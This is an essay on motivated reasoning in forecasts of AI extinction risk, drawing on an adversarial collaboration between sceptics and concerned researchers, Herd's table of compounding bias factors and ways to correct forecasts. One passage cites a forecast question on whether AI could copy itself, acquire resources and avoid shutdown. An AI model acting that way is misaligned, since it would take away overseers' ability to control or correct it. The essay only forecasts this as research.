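The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents agree to describe each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, which involved 22 people over eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The other 11, the concerned group, were researchers whom the organisers expected to put the risk of catastrophe above 10%. Participants argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's position. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

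| Question (median answers) | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, last forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
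| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Persuasion explains little of the small convergence in the first two rows. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, three of them because governments and the public had started taking AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4. At the start, the concerned group's median odds were more than 300 times the sceptics'. For dread alone to produce that gap, λL would have to be nearly 6, about 27 times the laboratory average. But the organisers had chosen people for their disagreement, so we should not expect an average bias to explain the gap.

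Both groups could summarise the opposing arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments is a poor explanation for their disagreement. But like Ruth's one-page summary, their summaries don't rule out wishful thinking.

Rosenberg and colleagues found a difference in how people set up the problem. Sceptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out, and concerned participants the things that must go right for it to survive. Both then multiplied. With invented numbers, five steps to extinction at 26% each give

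0.26⁵ ≈ 0.12%

and five conditions for survival at 95.6% each give

1 − 0.956⁵ ≈ 20%

These happen to match the two final medians. A person could arrive at either number without dread, although dread might influence which list they think of writing.

### What the sceptics believed

The low forecasts don't show that the sceptics assumed a superintelligent AI would be kind. For this project, an existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse lasting at least a million years that left fewer than a million people or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. A world in which an AI kept billions of people alive and miserable wouldn't count, so someone could answer 0.1% and still expect a horrific future.

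The sceptics mostly argued that human extinction was hard to bring about or that an AI had no particular reason to want it. One thought a superintelligence could have any attitude from benevolence to hatred, and gave a 15% chance that it would seek human extinction. Another pointed out that people kill cockroaches in their kitchens but don't hunt down every cockroach on Earth. Neither argument depends on AI being kind. Of their main arguments, the closest to the kindness assumption was that AI would learn human values from human data. But even the sceptic who made this argument most fully expected people to train AI with "pro-human goals and pro-human restrictions", which is a deliberate attempt to make it behave well.

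The groups nearly agreed about the risk over 1,000 years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause at least one of a set of outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being. People who couldn't bear to think about such futures would probably have given a lower estimate. One sceptic said that even a 1% risk was high.

A supporter of the charge could reply that a disaster in the year 2700 won't kill the children of anyone alive today. People who dread a catastrophe might therefore place it in the distant future rather than rule it out. The median date of 2450 for the displacement of humans fits that explanation, but it fits at least as well with the sceptics' general view that the world changes slowly. They also doubted that AI would soon bring explosive economic growth, which most people would welcome. Their doubt about growth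 doesn't cleanly separate the two explanations, because many participants took such growth as a sign that superintelligence had arrived, and someone who dreaded superintelligence could want to postpone both.

A better test of the sceptics' openness to bad news will come by the end of 2030. One question was whether, by then, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down outside a laboratory. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance, and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. The sceptics' median forecast of catastrophe was 1% if this happened and 0.1% if it didn't.

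People don't always update as they expect to. Several concerned participants predicted that new AI policies would hardly affect their forecasts, but some lowered them substantially after policymakers began paying attention. Still, the sceptics have recorded a number, so if such a finding comes and one of them stays at 0.1%, it will be fair to ask why. Two possible reasons would be dread and loyalty to an old forecast.

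Loyalty, or at least trust, already seems to affect which evidence forecasters find informative. For the sceptics, the most informative question was whether superforecasters would become more worried. The concerned group would learn a lot from news that well-known alignment researchers had halved their estimates, but the median sceptic would learn nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because each group expects the people it trusts to change their minds only for good reasons. They also mention motivated reasoning as one possible cause of the lasting disagreement, but leave it as a question for research.

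### Dread and worry

The published summaries of the tournament and the collaboration report how likely people thought the outcomes were and how many hours they spent on them, but not how much anyone dreaded them. The first prediction, which matters most, therefore remains unchecked. Other surveys of experts cover related questions but don't settle this one. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* asked 272 experts which AI risks mattered most and how severe they could become. An expert can rate a risk as extremely severe without dreading it, so severity ratings don't measure dread.

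Asking people how worried they are wouldn't be enough to show whether dread lowers their forecasts, because beliefs also cause worry. Someone who thinks extinction is 25% likely will usually worry more than someone who thinks it is 0.1% likely, even if both would find it equally terrible. Worried people would then tend to give higher probabilities, which could hide the effect of dread in lowering some of them. A better survey would ask people how distressing they would find extinction if it were certain, and separately ask how likely they think it is. The order of the questions should vary, because picturing extinction can change the forecast.

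One commenter on the tournament predicts that concerned forecasters would score higher on neuroticism, a tendency to feel anxiety and other unpleasant emotions, because anxious people start from a belief that the world is dangerous. If so, general anxiety could raise estimates of extinction while dread of extinction lowers them, and the two effects could cancel out in an average. The institute noticed that the sceptics were better at meeting deadlines and replying to emails, which suggests they may be more conscientious. It has said it would like to study personality properly.

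Even a good measure of dread couldn't replace the randomised experiment with the sealed machine, because people who feel more dread may also differ in other ways that affect their forecasts. Parents of young children, for example, may dread extinction more and also have less time to read about AI.

### Underestimating AI is a different mistake

Answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both experts and superforecasters underestimated AI progress. Experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the progress that occurred on three language model tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, and superforecasters had given 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had thought 8.6% likely and superforecasters 2.3%. The institute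 also says that the median expert in its 2026 panel appears to underestimate AI progress.

It is tempting to read this as wishful thinking by people who would rather AI stayed weak. But the error concerns what AI can do, and the kindness assumption concerns what a superintelligence would want. An engineer might put the chance of superintelligence by 2100 at 20%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 5%:

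0.20 × 0.05 = 1%

Suppose AI progresses faster than she expected, and she raises the first number to 60%:

0.60 × 0.05 = 3%

Her forecast of extinction has tripled, but she has learned nothing about whether a superintelligence would be kind. If wishful thinking had made her 5% estimate too low, the Olympiad results would not reveal or correct the error.

Dread could still have lowered the 20% figure by making superintelligence seem further away, but the tournament gives this idea little support. Experts thought extinction from AI was more likely than superforecasters did, yet they underestimated AI progress less. If fear led people to avoid thinking about superintelligence, one would expect the most frightened to underestimate progress more. The evidence isn't decisive, because the tournament didn't measure dread.

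The forecasts about green technology suggest a simpler explanation, which is that specialists expect faster progress in their own fields, whether the result is welcome or frightening. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, and the experts' forecast was almost twice as high as the superforecasters'. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on clean energy but closer on AI, which fits this explanation, although the optimism about clean energy and the low forecasts for AI might both look like wishful thinking if taken alone.

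### Whether forecasting skill carries over

Accuracy so far gives little reason to trust one side over the other. Experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate overall on the 38 questions, and the correlations between people's accuracy and their estimates of the long-run risks were all close to zero. Individual experts and superforecasters also failed to beat two very simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend.

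The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, but in 2009 they agreed on when to trust it. The environment has to be regular enough to learn from, and the expert needs a lot of practice in it, with quick and clear feedback. Chess players meet the same kinds of position thousands of times and soon find out which moves lose. People who pick shares may practise for just as long, but prices move for so many reasons that practice does little to improve their intuition.

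Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that partly meet these conditions. In one long-running project, the average question stayed open for 214 days. A forecaster could make hundreds of predictions, see most of the results within a year or two, and notice that she was usually overconfident. Most research on human forecasting covers periods of that length. In 25-year forecasts, experts have beaten simple extrapolation on at least some types of question, but they were much less accurate than in two-year forecasts.

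Predicting what a superintelligence would do to humanity meets none of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, so nobody has learned from experience which ones turn out kind. A forecaster who said in 2022 that humanity would survive until 2100 can't be proved right for 78 years, and if humanity dies out, no forecaster will be left to learn from the error. AI researchers do get quick feedback on how today's systems behave, but it trains their intuition about those systems rather than about superintelligence.

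A good forecasting record doesn't show whether a forecaster avoids wishful thinking on questions that have never been scored. A superforecaster who let her wishes influence her predictions about elections would get worse scores and could learn to stop. But she has never lost points for a wishful forecast about extinction. She may have become more honest in general, or only more careful about questions that will be scored.

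The collaboration also showed that such judgements can be unstable. Participants considered how their forecasts of an existential catastrophe would change if, by 2030, AI had killed large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events. After about ten minutes' thought, the concerned group treated this as one of the strongest reasons to raise their forecasts. After about an hour on a fuller version of the question, the median concerned participant said it would lower their forecast. Individual answers to the fuller version ranged from 6% to 90%. With answers this unstable, a bias of a few percentage points would be very hard to find in a group of 11.

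More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030. Researchers can then see whether the forecasters who did well over about eight years were hopeful or worried about 2100.

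## Correcting the forecast

A forecaster who suspects that her hopes have shaped her forecast has to decide today whether to change the number. She can't wait until 2030, let alone 2100, to find out whether her hopes misled her.

The arithmetic is easy. In the model of comfort and cost described earlier, dread multiplies a person's odds by a fixed amount, so dividing by that amount undoes the damage:

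corrected odds = reported odds ÷ inflation

The programmer who lost a week's sleep put the probability of a benign future at 90%, which is odds of 9 to 1. If she gave her one argument six times the weight it deserved, her corrected odds are 9 ÷ 6 = 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60%.

It is hard to know what number to divide her odds by. The average bias in the first four experiments with shocks and lost money inflates the odds by a factor of about 1.25, and correcting for that would lower her forecast only from 90% to 88%. Seth Herd, who wrote *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, thinks single experiments understate bias. Someone who thinks about a complicated question for months can go wrong at several stages, and the result of each stage feeds into the next.

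### How small biases could multiply

In his 2026 estimates, Herd divides forming a belief into four stages: framing the question, selecting evidence, judging it, and later remembering some of it. He counts each stage twice, once for a person's own bias and once for the bias she picks up from people she trusts. He then estimates the factor by which each bias inflates the odds of what she already believes or wants to believe, and multiplies these factors together for each of four imaginary types of thinker.

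| Type of thinker | Framing | Selecting | Judging | Remembering | The same four stages through other people, multiplied | Everything multiplied | Final factor, after an adjustment | A reported 90% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very careful | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.39 | 87% |
| Careful about selecting evidence | 1.25 | 1.1 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 1.69 | 2.86 | 2.30 | 80% |
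| Typical | 1.25 | 1.9 | 1.12 | 1.1 | 3.08 | 9.01 | 6.60 | 58% |
| In an echo chamber | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 10.08 | 63.50 | 44.70 | 17% |

The very careful thinker works against bias at every stage. Herd says he aspires to this but doesn't claim to manage it. The thinker who selects evidence carefully is his caricature of an average scientist, who reads both sides but stays attached to a favourite way of framing the question. The typical thinker represents the average volunteer in a psychology study, and the thinker in an echo chamber represents someone who makes no effort.

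If the programmer is a typical thinker, her corrected odds are 9 ÷ 6.60 = 1.36, or 58%. But she may not be sure that she is. Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that the typical factor applies to her, and 50% likely that she needs no correction. Then she should average the two probabilities:

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 58% = 74%

Averaging the two factors and dividing by the result would give 70%. This is a mistake because it treats her as certain of a medium-sized bias, when she is unsure whether she has a large one or none.

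### Guesses inside the table

Herd describes several of his inputs as guesses and invites readers to replace them. He calls the factors for framing a "pure wild guess". He also guessed that the very careful thinker's factors are about a third of the typical effects. After searching for studies and finding few that fit, he guessed that other people's influence is about as large as a person's own bias.

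The example of framing shows how far off such a guess could be. In 2022 Carlsmith listed six things that must all happen for AI to cause a catastrophe, and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%. Soares listed conditions that must all hold for AI to go well, and put the chance of ruin above 90%. Herd says that accepting either framing would move his own estimate a long way in that framing's direction. Soares's odds of ruin were at least 171 times Carlsmith's. If each framing had shifted the odds by a factor of 1.25, in opposite directions, together they would explain a ratio of only about 1.6. So either 1.25 is much too low or framing had little to do with this disagreement, and no experiment has tested which is true.

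The factor of 1.9 for selecting evidence looks more solid because it comes from the reading-choice studies described earlier. But a preference for agreeable reading isn't a Bayes factor. Suppose that the two sides have equally good essays, and that a reader gets through 19 hopeful ones and 10 grim ones. If each essay deserves a factor of 1.05 for its own side, the nine extra hopeful essays inflate her odds by

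1.05⁹ ≈ 1.6

If nine essays each deserve a factor of 1.2, together they inflate a reader's odds by 1.2⁹, or about 5.2. If all 19 hopeful essays repeat one argument, and she notices, the last 18 shouldn't change her odds. The same reading habit can therefore do almost no harm or a great deal.

The factor for judging evidence has a similar problem. Herd takes the 1.12 from studies in which people rated agreeable evidence roughly 8–16% higher, such as 4 instead of 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Nobody knows how much half a point on such a scale changes a reader's odds. The table also applies the factor only once, however much she reads. If she overrated each of ten hopeful essays by a factor of 1.12, her odds would be about three times too high from that stage alone.

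Then there is the adjustment that produces the final factor. Biases at different stages don't always push the same way, so Herd assumes a correlation of 0.7 between them, and his text describes multiplying the total by 0.7. For the typical thinker that would give 6.31, not 6.60. With B as the total, the figures in the table fit a different formula:

final factor = 1 + 0.7(B − 1)

This is the more sensible of the two, because plain multiplication would turn a factor of 1, which means no bias, into 0.7, and so change an unbiased person's forecast. But since these factors multiply, raising the total to the power of 0.7 would be at least as natural. The typical factor would then be about 4.7, and the programmer's 90% would become 66% instead of 58%.

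Herd offers one rough check from politics. Polls in the United States have found a gap of 57 percentage points between Republicans and Democrats on whether the 2020 election was stolen, and a gap of about 40 points on whether humans are warming the climate. These gaps suggest that groups can drift very far apart, but they measure how many people hold a belief, not how far one person has inflated her odds. The two groups also get their news from different places. The stages may overlap too, because someone who reads whatever her friends recommend has one source of lopsided reading, and the table includes it twice. Herd also left out the effect of people adopting each other's conclusions, which would shift the estimate in the opposite direction and which he thinks could matter a lot.

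The table shows that modest biases could add up to a large one. A forecaster can try several of its factors to see whether her conclusion still holds. She can't use it to learn which type of thinker she is, and no study has checked whether people of any type inflate their odds by the amounts listed.

It also doesn't support the charge against optimists in particular, because most of its factors describe confirmation bias, which affects pessimists as well. Leon, the pessimist who put extinction at 90%, would have to divide his odds by 6.60 too, and would also end at 58%. If extinction and a benign future were the only possibilities, he and the programmer would start 80 points apart and finish 16 points apart, though nothing would have shown either of them to be wrong.

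### Rain and hospitals

In some fields people measure the bias before they remove it. In 2002, Eric Floehr began collecting American weather forecasts and comparing them with what happened. When the Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 5% of the time, though its 70% forecasts were about right. Some local television stations often forecast a 100% chance of rain, but it rained on only 70% of those days. The National Weather Service had no such bias.

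A viewer who knows this can correct the Weather Channel's 20% to 5%, which means dividing the odds by 4.75. But its 70% forecast is already accurate, and the same division would wrongly lower it to 33%. Dividing the odds can't correct the local stations' 100% at all, because certainty means infinite odds, which stay infinite when divided. So even for rain, the right correction depends on the number reported, and a viewer can learn it only from the records.

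The records also have to be long. An honest forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain on each of ten days still has an 11% chance of seeing no rain. It takes about 100 such forecasts, with rain after only five, before luck becomes a very poor explanation.

The British government corrects for optimism in a similar way when it plans buildings and computer systems. HM Treasury's *Optimism Bias*, guidance from 2003, tells officials to raise their cost estimates by percentages that the consultants Mott MacDonald worked out from past projects. The full increase is 24% for a standard building, 51% for an unusual one and 200% for equipment and software. These figures are roughly the average amounts by which past projects exceeded the estimates in their outline business cases.

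Officials start with the full increase and may reduce it only as far as they have dealt with the causes of past overruns. In the guidance's example, a specialist hospital has an estimated cost of £100 million, and the 51% increase brings it to £151 million. The planners then choose a contractor with experience of such hospitals, reuse a proven design, survey the site and improve the business case. Those steps address about 24% of the usual bias, so the increase falls to 39% and the estimate to £139 million, plus just under £1 million for the extra work. Planners can't reduce the increase just because they feel they have been realistic, and somebody independent should verify the evidence for any reduction.

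Mott MacDonald had too little data to recommend a percentage for overstated benefits, so the guidance doesn't include one. Officials are asked instead to work out how far the benefits could fall before the project stopped being worthwhile. The Department for Transport also relies on records, and its *TAG* guidance includes a workbook of curves for comparing a new scheme with similar ones.

There are no finished superintelligence projects to compare a forecast with. A forecaster could use other cases, but she would make her forecast more hopeful if she chose new technologies that frightened people and turned out fairly safe, and gloomier if she chose encounters between stronger and weaker species. Dread could easily influence which comparison she finds more relevant.

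### Questions with earlier answers

The programmer has no past cases to go on, but she can tie her distant forecast to a nearer one. If she is right that cleverer minds are less cruel, cleverer AI models should treat weaker ones better, even when nobody trained them to. She could ask whether, by the end of 2028, an independent laboratory will find that more capable models give up more points in a game to respect a weaker program's wishes.

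Suppose she gives this a 50% chance. She says that a positive finding would raise her forecast of a benign future to 95%, and that a negative one would lower it to 85%. Her numbers are consistent:

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 85% = 90%

If the laboratory finds nothing of the kind, she should lower her estimate to 85%. She chose that number before she knew the result, so she can't later dismiss the game as a silly test without noticing that she has changed her mind about it.

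The exercise can also expose an inconsistency immediately. If she had said 95% after good news and 90% after bad news, her forecast today should be 92.5%. Her actual forecast of 90% would mean that she plans to raise it after good news but not lower it after bad news.

She still has to judge how the near and distant questions are linked, and dread can affect her judgement. A critic may think a negative result should move her forecast to 60%. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) warns that the field has only "elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". A model's behaviour in a game could be a very poor proxy for what a superintelligence would do to people.

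Conditional forecasts are also weaker evidence about causes than they seem. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mask mandate. A forecaster who is sure that masks save lives may still expect more deaths if a government mandates them, because governments are more likely to do so when an epidemic is already bad. Similarly, someone might think a catastrophe more likely if governments pass strict AI laws, only because something alarming would probably have to happen first. That forecast wouldn't be a reason to oppose the laws.

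### Predicting another panel's forecast

Forecasters normally can't be rewarded for accuracy until the outcome is known. Reciprocal scoring avoids the wait by splitting good forecasters into separate panels and paying each member according to how closely she predicts the other panel's median forecast. Scott Alexander explains in *Mantic Monday 11/15* that if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to give.

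Forecasters who are rewarded for agreeing with one another could settle on an answer that takes little work. Suppose three forecasters win a prize if they all give the same figure for deaths from pandemics over the next century. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after building a serious model. If each expects the others to give a particular figure, none of them gains by giving a different one. Karger and colleagues argue that only the careful answer remains stable if everyone knows that at least one of the three always does the work, and everyone believes that careful people will agree.

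To test the method, researchers asked 1,284 people to forecast ten things that would be known within a month, including Covid cases, the weather and oil prices. They promised one group prizes for accuracy and another group prizes for matching a panel of superforecasters. A third group could win money only by lottery. On a scale where lower means more accurate, the median scores were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel group and −0.34 for the lottery group. On a second measure, which took account of people's whole range of estimates, the panel group did slightly worse than the accuracy group. Rewarding people for matching the panel therefore worked nearly as well as rewarding them for accuracy, at least for short-term questions with plenty of public information.

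In a second study, two teams totalling 22 experienced forecasters predicted in August 2020 how many Americans would die from Covid. The teams largely agreed about which policies would save the most lives, with a correlation of 0.83 between their rankings. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 was 280,000, and the country reported just under 379,000, which was still within the range they thought plausible. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, and the count had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. There is no evidence that wishful thinking caused either error, and the study covers only one epidemic, but it shows that two independent panels can agree and both be much too hopeful.

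This is a serious weakness for anyone worried about motivated reasoning. Suppose that dread has raised every estimate of the probability of a benign future, on both panels, from 80% to 90%. One member notices the bias in herself and privately goes back to 80%. The other panel's median will still be 90%, so the prize rewards her for reporting 90% instead of her corrected estimate.

Karger and colleagues recognise that people may bend their answers towards a bias they expect in others. To prevent this, they rely on forecasters with strong records, whom nobody has reason to suspect of bias. But nobody has a record on superintelligence, and even for nearer-term questions about AI, a forecasting researcher commenting in *Stripped of all AI-centred argumentation, the reply is left mostly empty* counts finding the accurate forecasters among the field's big remaining challenges. Organisers could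 put optimists on one panel and pessimists on the other, so that the same wish didn't affect both. But then each side would win by describing what the other believes, whether or not that belief was true.

The prize can at least make people work harder, as it did in the first study. The extra effort may be useful, though larger prizes did little to reduce wishful thinking about tilted patches.

### Ranges and borrowed opinions

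Herd recommends giving a range, such as 10–30%, instead of a single figure like 20%. The programmer might say 58–90%, where 58% applies a typical thinker's correction and 90% applies none. Her friend would learn that she isn't sure how far to trust herself, and that a good argument could change her forecast a lot.

Giving a range doesn't remove a bias, since dread can shift both ends. Someone who expects a technology in "2–4 years" without explanation may have modelled every cause and found that nobody could do better, or may have guessed, so she should say which. When she has to act, she will still need a single number, such as the 74% from averaging the two possibilities.

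Herd also suggests that people state two forecasts, one from their own reading and one that takes account of what others think. This helps because borrowed opinions are easy to count more than once. Suppose that Priya, Tom and Hana all begin at even odds. Priya reads evidence worth a factor of 3 and says 75%. Tom has read nothing, but he trusts Priya, so he also says 75%. Hana hears from both of them, assumes that they reached their views separately, and calculates

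1 × 3 × 3 = 9

Hana ends at 90%, and all three are relying on what Priya read. If Tom had said "50% on my own, 75% after talking to Priya", she would have stopped at 75%.

In a large community this can happen repeatedly, until everybody is confident because everybody else is. Herd thinks few people state both numbers, and he admits that nobody can fully separate their own view from the views of people they respect. Even a rough separation would have prevented most of Hana's error. It also makes bias easier to correct, because a forecaster can correct her own view before consulting other people, who may not share her dread.

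### Correcting too much

Herd accepts that people could overcompensate for bias but doubts that anybody does. Two commenters on his essay said they might be exceptions. One had taken the confidence quiz in Galef's *The Scout Mindset* and scored as quite underconfident, partly because a low number had felt safer. The other found, after a few months of forecasting on a public website, that they needed to be slightly more confident, and wondered whether a book about superforecasters had caused this. Two people's recollections don't show how common overcompensation is, but Herd warns that his essay could make some readers underconfident.

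An unnecessary correction can do as much harm as a missing one. A common way to score a forecast is to square its distance from the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the programmer says 90% when the evidence supports 58%, her expected score is worse by 0.32², or about 0.10. It is worse by the same amount if she says 58% when the evidence supports 90%. Saying 74%, halfway between the two, makes it worse by only about 0.03 in either case, so a moderate correction makes sense when she doesn't know how biased she is.

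Large corrections can also move a forecast further than the evidence supports. Herd's factor for someone in an echo chamber would lower the programmer's forecast from 90% to 17%. If she began at even odds and had only overrated a weak hopeful argument, an honest rereading could lower her forecast only to 50%. To reach 17%, she would need real evidence against a benign future that she had missed or dismissed. She could look for that evidence instead of applying the factor.

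The easiest way to overcorrect is to count the same motive twice. Suppose the programmer goes back to her argument on a calmer day, decides that it deserves a factor of 1.5 after all, and lowers her forecast to 60%. She has now dealt with the effect of her dread on that argument. If she remembers that she was frightened and divides by six again, she gets

1.5 ÷ 6 = 0.25

or 20%, although she has learned nothing new about AI. Her friend would make the same mistake if he marked her 60% down because of her bad week, so she should tell him what her first number was and why she changed it.

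Several signs of bias, such as a lopsided reading log, a page of hostile thoughts and a search that stopped too soon, may all come from one fear. Together they make it more likely that the fear affected the forecaster's estimate, but they don't justify reducing it separately for each sign.

### Precaution and the decision

The Weather Channel deliberately exaggerated small chances of rain because viewers tend to take a 5% chance to mean a dry day and get annoyed when it rains. Some people who worry about AI may likewise think it responsible to overstate the probability of extinction, since underestimating it would be much worse than a false alarm.

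Exaggerating a forecast causes trouble because people use the same number for different decisions. Suppose a farmer can cover his hay for £20 and loses £200 if rain falls on it uncovered. Covering it is worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 10%. If the forecast says 20% on 100 days when the true chance is 5%, he spends £2,000 on covers to save about £1,000 worth of hay. A couple who would lose £10,000 if it rained on their wedding should pay £300 for a marquee even at 5%, so they didn't need the exaggeration. Once the farmer finds out about it, he may also start ignoring correct forecasts.

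Someone can honestly think a benign future is 90% likely and still have good reason to spend a great deal on precautions if the remaining 10% is extinction. If she raises the 10% to 40% because extinction would be terrible, and then considers how terrible it would be when she decides what to do, she has counted its badness twice.

If she keeps the two apart, she may not need to know exactly how biased she is. Officials who can't estimate a cost precisely sometimes calculate its switching value, the point at which it would change their decision. HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (2026) describes an imaginary project that requires an initial investment of £2 million. If nothing else changed, that investment could rise to £2.582 million before the project stopped being worthwhile, so officials only have to judge whether an overrun of 29% is likely.

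The programmer can do this with her own bias. Suppose, to keep it simple, that the future will be either benign or horrific. She has decided to give money to AI safety research if the chance of a horrific universe is at least 5%, and to leave her job and work on the problem if it is at least 30%. Her uncorrected forecast puts it at 10%, so she should be giving money already, whatever her friend thinks of her motives. She should leave her job if the odds of a benign future are really 7 to 3, or 2.33, which would mean that she has inflated them by

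9 ÷ 2.33 ≈ 3.9

The average bias in the laboratory is far too small for that, but Herd's factor for a typical thinker is large enough. At the averaged forecast of 74%, she would stay where she is, but by a small margin.
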